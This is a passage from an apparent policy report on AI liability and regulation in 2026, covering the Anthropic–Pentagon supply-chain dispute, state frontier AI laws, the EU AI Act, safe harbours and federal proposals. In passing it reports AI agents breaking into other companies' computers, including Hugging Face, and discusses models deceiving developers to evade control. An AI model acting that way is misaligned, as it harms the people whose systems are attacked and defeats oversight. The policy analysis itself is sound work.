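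On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke a law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military could do business with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

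| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Anthropic won on most claims, and the court blocked this designation and the wider bans | The department may keep Anthropic out of its contracts |

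Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the two laws define the risk differently, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. The district court also accepted that the department could choose whichever AI vendor it liked. But the judges disagreed about the government's motives and treated the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The district court had examined what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

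The appeals court split two to one, and the dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

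### What happens when the buyer wants fewer safeguards

The restrictions that caused the dispute were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. Even if the department had agreed to them, Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report, so the terms would have offered limited protection to people who might be watched or attacked.

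The appeals court's reasoning could also affect stronger safeguards. According to Mondaq, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company could not alter the model once the department had it. A developer that wants defence contracts now has a reason to avoid training refusals into its models, or to build a version without them. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The officials were supporting Anthropic, and nobody has yet shown that the ruling led another developer to weaken a safeguard.

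The contract gave the department little leverage because it was worth at most about $100 million a year, a little over 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue by the end of October 2026. The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger, and ordinary buyers cannot put this kind of pressure on a seller. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Defence contractors may have to certify that they do not use its products in covered work, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order as an active requirement.

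Competition between developers weakens restrictions too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the department said their agreement included safety protections, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Whoever was right, a developer that insists on protecting outsiders risks losing the sale to one that asks for less, unless the law holds every seller to the same limit.

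## Regulation: from legal duty to engineering requirement

A law that holds every seller to the same limit must specify in advance what developers should do, whereas a court can wait for an accident and make the responsible party pay for the harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four grounds for choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to run.

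### Shavell's comparison applied to frontier AI

The best argument for liability is that developers know more about their systems than regulators do. Developers run the tests, keep the logs and employ many of the specialists. In November 2025, weeks before the state's main frontier AI law took effect, California's attorney general was still planning to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The developers' advantage is smaller for catastrophes, because none of them has experienced one. A regulator can also collect findings from all the developers, while each developer sees mainly its own.

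The next two grounds favour regulation. No developer could pay for a $1 trillion loss, and many harms would never lead to a successful lawsuit. Victims of a cyberattack, for instance, may not learn which model the attacker used.

Liability usually has lower administrative costs than regulation, because courts spend money only on accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check everyone. This advantage matters a great deal when there are millions of car drivers to check, but less for frontier AI, where a regulator would check only a handful of companies, although each check needs scarce experts.

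Shavell formalised the argument in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). Regulation leads to the wrong precautions because the regulator doesn't know each company's risk, and liability does too because companies may not be sued or may be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Developer A is rich and expects to pay for 60% of the harm it causes. Developer B is small and expects to pay for 10%. A basic precaution costs $1 million a year and saves outsiders $3 million at either company. An expensive precaution costs $5 million and saves outsiders $10 million at A but only $2 million at B. The regulator knows these figures but cannot tell which company is which, so it must apply the same rule to both.

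| Approach | What the developers do | Yearly benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawsuits alone** | A takes both precautions; B takes neither | $7 million |
| **A rule requiring both precautions, without lawsuits** | Both developers take both | $6 million |
| **A rule requiring the basic precaution, plus lawsuits** | Both take the basic one; A also takes the expensive one | $9 million |

The rule makes B do the minimum, and the threat of lawsuits makes A do more. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without them.

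### Disclosure, process, audit and conditions for release

Laws can require very different things of a developer worried about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A disclosure law makes the developer publish what tests it ran and what it found. A process law makes it write a plan for testing and follow the plan. An audit law makes it pay an outsider to check that it followed the plan. A safety condition bars it from releasing the model until the model meets some standard.

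Only a safety condition directly keeps a dangerous model off the market. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law because the Illinois law makes companies disclose information but does not let the state judge which models are good or bad. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the law's audits as a shift from documenting safety processes to showing that they work. That is an improvement, but a developer could pass an audit by faithfully running a poor test.

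California and New York have both considered safety conditions on releasing AI models and backed away from them. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a similar ban. Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version follows SB 53, a later and milder California law that a California Assembly committee described as "very light-touch".

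### The laws in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act and three state laws impose duties on frontier developers because of the severe risks their models might create. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the Illinois audits have not started.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Follows California, with the same revenue threshold | Follows California, with the same revenue threshold |
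| **Harm threshold** | No fixed number: large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Follows California | Follows California |
| **Internal use before release** | Partly | Yes | Follows California | Yes |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Penalties sought by the attorney general |
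| **Start date** | Duties: 2 August 2025; fines: 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | First filings: January 2027; audits: January 2028 |

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Act states these duties in a few sentences, and the code's safety and security chapter turns them into detailed commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but has to prove its compliance some other way. For models already on the market when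 the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act is less clear about models that a developer uses only internally. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the code commit to assessing risks throughout development, but that commitment applies to models intended for the European market. A developer that kept its most powerful model for its own research might have no EU obligations for that model.

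The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. By default, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months. A late amendment made those summaries confidential, according to the legislature's analysis of the bill.

The California definition of catastrophic risk is narrow in other ways. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or have evaded control. All the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, so suicides by separate users after long conversations with a chatbot would not together count as a catastrophe, however many there were. The European code is broader because it also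 covers harmful manipulation, and signatories are expected to look for further risks.

The duty to report incidents is narrower still, because in most cases the harm must already have happened. Developers must report a catastrophe that has occurred, or a death or injury caused by loss of control or by stolen model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). They must report a near miss only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. After AI agents broke into other companies' computers in 2026, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered the OpenAI case, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the narrower approach a mistake.

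Reporting deadlines also differ. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. The European code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

A new office within New York's financial regulator will administer the RAISE Act and enforce parts of it, and the state's attorney general will enforce other parts, according to Davis Polk. A regulator with its own staff could build expertise that a prosecutor with many other duties would struggle to acquire.

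In Illinois, SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate in the United States. According to Wilson Sonsini, the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement.

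Two California bills proposed in 2025 dealt with the people and organisations that check AI systems, but did not define what makes a model safe. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

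### Small developers and federal contracts

Shavell's argument for regulation is strongest for small developers, because they are the least able to pay for a catastrophe, but the state laws are weakest for them. SB 53 imposes most of its duties only on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. The law's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a small one that hid an incident would not face the $1 million fine.

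The legislature wanted to avoid burdening small companies that are well behind the leaders, but the other threshold, 10^26 training operations, already excludes most of them. A company that can afford that much computing power can probably afford to write a safety framework too.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The Pentagon could therefore use a contract to override some of the state's requirements, much as it tried to override Anthropic's own requirements.

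### From the legal text to a test report

The duty to test for loss of control shows how much a statutory requirement can change by the time developers carry it out. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it does not mention loss of control.

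The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For loss of control, the code lists behaviours that developers should consider, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The developer must define in advance how much risk it would accept, run the tests, usually bring in outside evaluators, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office. It must not go ahead with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable by the standard it has set itself.

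SB 53 leaves more to developers. They must write a framework describing how they manage the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. The law doesn't name any tests, but developers have to follow the framework they write. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable of cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model also had long-range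 autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but conceded in its safety report that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted an unclear sentence in it, and chose the test that decided whether the rule applied. It may have been right on each point, but an outside regulator would have found it very hard to prove a violation, even though the law plainly requires a developer to comply with its own framework.

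A missing document is easier to prove because anyone can check whether it exists, though a published assessment could still be a bad one. In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second complaint, about OpenAI's latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's claim that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so.

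### Penalties and revenue

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $81 billion a year. For a company with that yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be about $2.4 billion, and the largest California fine for one violation would be about $1 million, or six and a half minutes of revenue.

The effect of these sums on a developer's decision depends on the chance of having to pay them. Suppose a developer could save $5 million by skipping a set of tests it promised in its framework, with a 20% chance that a regulator would find out and impose the largest possible fine. In Europe, the expected fine would be about $490 million, so the developer would run the tests. In California, it would be $200,000 for one violation, so on money alone the developer would skip them. The expected fine would match the savings only if the regulator penalized 25 separate violations,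 and SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them.

California's legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million late in the bill's passage. New York cut both of its maximums by 90%, so a repeat violation will cost a developer at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original $30 million would be only a few hours' revenue for Anthropic.

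Fines in Europe will probably be well below the maximum, since the Commission must consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted. The Commission's power over the product may matter more than fines, because it can tell a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European market. In the earlier insurance example, a one-month delay cost a developer about $830 million in revenue. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no similar power to halt a release.

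Developers also have reasons to comply beyond these sums. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would embarrass it in front of customers, and families suing over an injury would quote the finding in court.

### Enforcement so far

Authorities have had little time to enforce any of these laws. The Commission gained its power to fine model providers only in August 2026, and SB 53 is less than a year old. The Midas Project's complaints are so far public allegations by an advocacy group, not findings by a court or regulator.

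California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. California's unfair competition law can also punish a business for breaking other statutes, so claims under it can overlap with claims under statutes such as SB 53.

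The older laws may be more powerful. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation, along with monitoring and secure testing environments. That is far less than $1 million, but courts can count each misleading message, or each customer who received one, as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, under the unfair competition law and a related law on false advertising. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from its risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer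 has identified.

SB 53 could still help in cases like this because it requires developers to put promises in writing. If a company publishes a framework and then ignores it, the state can sue under SB 53 and may also be able to argue that the company deceived the public.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that breaks it owes no fine.

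As written, the accord's promise of an auditor goes beyond what California requires and resembles the Illinois law. It could also take effect sooner, since the Illinois audits do not start until 2028. But a signatory could choose a lenient auditor or quietly drop the audit.

Earlier promises to the White House had mixed results. Jennifer Wang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made from 2023 onwards, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 50%, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. Companies may have good reason to keep security measures secret, so their real performance was probably better, but outsiders could not tell whether they had kept their word.

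A voluntary promise can acquire some legal force. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls, a state can sue it for deception. As with the eight states' lawsuits over ChatGPT, the company could avoid that liability by making vaguer claims.

### What developers were already doing

Many of the practices these laws require predate them. Anthropic published its first policy on scaling models safely in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. SB 53 itself includes a finding that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. A company's published framework is therefore poor evidence that the law had any effect.

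Some changes do follow from the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, though it said it had followed many of the required practices since 2023. The regular summaries of internal risks are a better example, because developers had not routinely sent them to a state government before. Only officials can read these summaries, so outsiders cannot judge whether writing them has made developers more careful.

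Making a framework binding is probably the larger change. A developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty, whereas before 2026 it faced criticism. OpenAI had to defend its reading of a single sentence within days of a release. A binding framework may also make developers more cautious about what they promise.

The effect should be easiest to see among developers that did little before. The legislature found that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. Comparing those companies' safety tests from before and after January 2026 would be more informative than anything published so far. Starting in 2027, California must also publish yearly summaries of critical incidents and whistleblowers' reports. These will be anonymous and combined, so they may show how often developers report problems but not which developers improved.

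### Whether regulators know enough

A regulator that understands AI less well than the developers may require useless tests and overlook important ones. The state laws partly avoid this by letting each developer design its own process. But officials still need to recognise a bad process, and they may not get enough information to do so. California receives only summaries of the internal assessments. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe and justify the cuts and keep the full version for five years.

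Insiders can fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. An engineer on another team who reported the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A late amendment removed contractors from SB 53's protection.

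Regulators' lack of technical knowledge is a stronger reason to avoid detailed technical rules than to avoid disclosure requirements. A regulator that doesn't know how to test for deception can still learn a lot by comparing how five developers do it, if it can read their full results.

### Rules that go out of date

Thresholds based on computing power will cover the wrong models if training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, then after a little over three years a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that once took 10^26, and SB 53 would not cover the new model. The law counts computing power used in training and later fine-tuning, but not the extra computing power used to run a model for longer on a task.

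The laws can adapt. California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can adjust its threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The AI Act also requires tests to reflect the state of the art, so this requirement becomes more demanding as methods improve. Because of this flexibility, a developer may not know in advance whether its tests will satisfy the regulator.

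A fixed rule can be worth having even if it will eventually look dated. The government's car standards of the 1960s helped people before anyone had a perfect theory of crashes. The objection that rules will become dated is more persuasive for loss of control than for, say, the protection of model weights, because AI researchers know of few safeguards against loss of control that are as well tested as a seat belt.

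### Standards that firms write for themselves

SB 53 penalizes developers that break their promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise. This gives them a reason to promise less, since a developer that commits to ten tests and runs nine breaks the law, while one that commits to five vague "assessments" and runs them all does not. OpenAI's 2025 framework says that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI could then reduce its precautions and still comply with its framework. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

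The European code is a partial remedy, because it specifies risks that developers must consider and gives the AI Office a reason to question a framework that handles them badly. Lawsuits are another. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry did not carry them. He reasoned that an entire industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A jury could likewise decide that a developer followed its framework to the letter and was still negligent. SB 53 allows for this, since complying with it does not excuse anyone from duties under other laws.

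The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer followed its own framework. To judge whether the framework is adequate, they would need a standard written by someone else, so the audits will not raise minimum safety requirements by themselves.

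## Standards, safe harbours and liability shields

A standard describes in writing how to build, test or manage a product, and many organisations agree to use it. Juries, insurers, buyers and regulators all need something to compare an AI system with, and they can all use the same standard. They can then build on one another's work, but a weak standard can weaken liability, insurance, procurement and regulation at once.

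### One standard in four places

A company that sells a chatbot to state benefits offices might hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The offices may ask for the certificate before they buy, and the company's insurer may want it too. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider which standards an auditor has checked a customer against, and to use the audit report to speed up underwriting. They also want reinsurers to encourage this, and possibly to make some standards a minimum requirement for cover.

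The certificate could also help the company with a regulator. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have let a company that found and fixed its own violation defend itself against the state by showing that it followed ISO/IEC 42001 or the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect, with a law that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A Texas law in force since January 2026 contains a similar defence.

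Suppose a company's chatbot wrongly tells a disabled man that he cannot claim a benefit, and he sues. The company can show the jury its certificate of compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care. American courts usually allow such evidence but do not treat it as conclusive. A claimant can also use a standard, because the company will find it hard to dismiss a safeguard as impractical if competitors have already adopted it.

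These uses reinforce each other. If the certificate costs $400,000 a year, the company might not buy it for $150,000 of extra profit from contracts. But if it also saves $100,000 each in premiums, expected fines and expected damages, it is worth $450,000 a year.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company define its own checks, so a company can pass with a limit that is too lenient. For example, a chatbot company might decide that 5% of answers about eligibility may be wrong, measure 4%, and pass. If the buyer, the insurer, the regulator and the claimant's expert each tested the chatbot independently, and each had a 30% chance of noticing that the limit was too lenient, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them noticed. If they all relied on one auditor with the same 30% chance, the overall chance would be only 30%.

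A certified company gains nothing by cutting its error rate from 4% to 1% if everyone already accepts its certificate. The standard, meant as a minimum, then becomes in practice the most that anyone provides. This is less likely when an outside evaluator sets the pass mark, as under AIUC-1, or when a jury can still find a certified company careless. A safe harbour may take that power away from the jury.

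### Safe harbours and private regulators

A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability if the firm meets stated conditions. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches.

Two proposals for AI would have private bodies decide what counts as safe enough. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments set the result they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the result.

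Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, proposes voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Certified developers would gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Ball relies on this protection to attract developers, whereas Hadfield and Clark would compel them to take part.

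An early version of California's SB 813, which offered certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits, was close to Ball's plan. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, offers no such defence, so a developer that complies with it can still be liable under other laws.

Supporters of safe harbours argue that developers need certainty. Two juries may disagree about whether the same safeguard was reasonable, and a developer that cannot predict the verdict may spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. Immunity would also make developers more willing to commission outside audits. An audit normally produces a written list of a company's weaknesses, which a claimant may later obtain and read to a jury, and a developer can avoid creating that evidence by not commissioning the audit.

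The main objection is that developers could gain immunity without reducing harm. In the earlier example, a $5 million precaution lowers strangers' expected losses from $20 million a year to $10 million, and a developer that expects to pay for 60% of the harm will take it. If a state gives full immunity to any developer with a $2 million certificate, and the certifier does not require the precaution, the developer will buy the certificate and drop the precaution. It saves $3 million in costs and $6 million in expected damages, while strangers' expected losses return to $20 million a year.

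A better certifier would require the precaution, so that immunity cost $7 million in all. Even this might achieve little, as the table shows.

| Share of the harm the developer expects to pay | Without a safe harbour | With a voluntary safe harbour that costs $7 million |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | Skips the precaution and expects to pay $2 million in damages | Does not join, so nothing changes |
| **40%** | Skips the precaution and expects to pay $8 million in damages | Joins and takes the precaution |
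| **60%** | Takes the precaution and expects to pay $6 million in damages | Joins and takes the same precaution, but victims get nothing |

With these numbers, the safe harbour improves safety only for developers that expect to pay between 35% and 50% of the harm. Immunity is worth little to companies with few assets, which are also the companies that lawsuits deter least. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version would apply to them too.

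Their version still depends on good private regulators. Developers would choose and pay the regulators, much as banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage bonds before 2008. The government could remove a regulator whose clients had too many accidents, but this check is of little use for catastrophes, because a lax regulator's clients might go decades without one.

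A legislature could reduce the danger by giving certified developers weaker protection from liability. The certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could overturn with evidence, or it could protect the developer only from punitive damages. Either would still give developers some reason to accept an audit without making the certifier's list the definitive test of safety.

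### Shields for the largest disasters

A liability shield removes or caps liability for a class of firms or harms, sometimes with few conditions. SB 3444, which Illinois considered in 2026, would have shielded frontier developers from liability when their models caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety and transparency reports. WIRED reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois adopted a different frontier AI law, SB 315, which requires yearly audits.

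SB 3444 would have created a strange incentive, because a developer that carelessly caused $1.1 billion of property damage could have owed nothing, while one that carelessly caused $900 million could have owed all of it. The bill's main condition for avoiding liability was also easy to meet, since the largest developers already published the kind of reports it required.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that does the opposite. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if the victims could not prove a defect. Anyone who released a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. Following a standard would not excuse a developer, though an insurer could still use the standard to judge which developers were less likely to need a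 payout. The institute's second model bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would settle one of the main disputes in the chatbot cases.

Developers can also limit what they pay through contracts. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term affects how the developer and its customer split the costs, but only a change in the law can take away the claim of a third party who never agreed to the term.

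### How a shield removes the insurer

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that criminals will use a developer's model to do $500 million of damage to strangers, and that courts would make the developer pay $300 million of it. The developer's expected liability is $3 million a year. An insurer offers cover for $2 million a year if the developer checks the identity of anyone who wants to use the model for hacking tests. The checks cost $1 million a year and halve the risk. The developer accepts because the premium and the checks together cost the same as its expected liability without them, and without insurance it might have to find $300 million at once.

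Then the legislature bars claims against developers for other people's crimes. The developer no longer needs the policy, so it cancels it and stops checking identities. This saves $3 million a year, but strangers' expected losses rise from $2.5 million to $5 million. Victims can claim only from the criminals, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

The shield also affects insurers that cover deployers. If a bank's insurer pays a victim for harm caused by a faulty model, it can often try to recover some of the money from the developer. Under a broad shield, the insurer would have to absorb the loss, and the developer would hear fewer complaints from insurers about its model.

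A law can limit liability and still impose strict insurance conditions. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes an October discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus of compulsory AI insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act. That Act combines a cap on nuclear operators' liability with required insurance and a shared fund. SB 3444 would have provided for a published report but no fund for victims.

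### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The main proposals would have very different effects on victims' right to sue and on the states' power to make their own rules.

| Proposal | Right to sue | State law | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House framework** (20 March) | Limits developers' liability for other people's unlawful use of their models, though its scope is unclear | Removes AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keeps many general laws | Recommendations to Congress |
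| **Blackburn draft** (18 March) | Creates broad new claims against developers | Displaces some state rules but keeps the common law | Discussion draft |
| **Obernolte-Trahan draft** (4 June), then the FRONTIER Act (23 July) | Leaves general liability law in place | Bars some state rules for developers; a planned revision would keep the stronger ones | Introduced in the House; under revision |
| **Senate negotiations** (September) | Creates a duty of care, but it is unclear whether victims could use it | Overrides state AI laws | No text published by mid-September |
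| **CLAIM Act** (7 October) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Unclear | Draft in the House |

Mondaq compares the White House proposal to Section 230, since both separate a company's legal responsibility from that of the people who misuse its service. The proposal would stop states from penalising developers for third parties' unlawful conduct. A "penalty" literally means a fine, not compensation, so families like those in Tumbler Ridge might still be able to sue. A broader version could end such lawsuits entirely.

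*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that by October the administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. This does not necessarily contradict the March framework, since a developer could be liable for what its own agents do but not for a criminal's use of its model. However, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports experts' doubts about whether American law covers rogue agents at all. If it doesn't, relying on lawsuits instead of new rules would leave people harmed by these agents unable to sue and unprotected by new rules.

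Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, published a draft bill of almost 300 pages two days before the White House framework. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) says that developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, including claims for financial losses and damaged reputations. Claimants would not need to identify a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Courts could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limited liability, which might affect the "solely responsible" clause. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years. Her plan and the White House's are both meant to create a single set of national rules, but hers would expose developers to many more lawsuits.

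Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill for the most advanced AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that the government could block a model it judged unsafe. The duty would work like regulation if only the government could enforce it. If victims could also rely on it in court, they would no longer have to persuade a judge that a developer owes a duty to strangers, which is a major obstacle in the shooting cases.

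The CLAIM Act targets that obstacle more directly. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft would clarify developers' liability for harm done by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Of the proposals in the table, it most clearly addresses non-product accidents.

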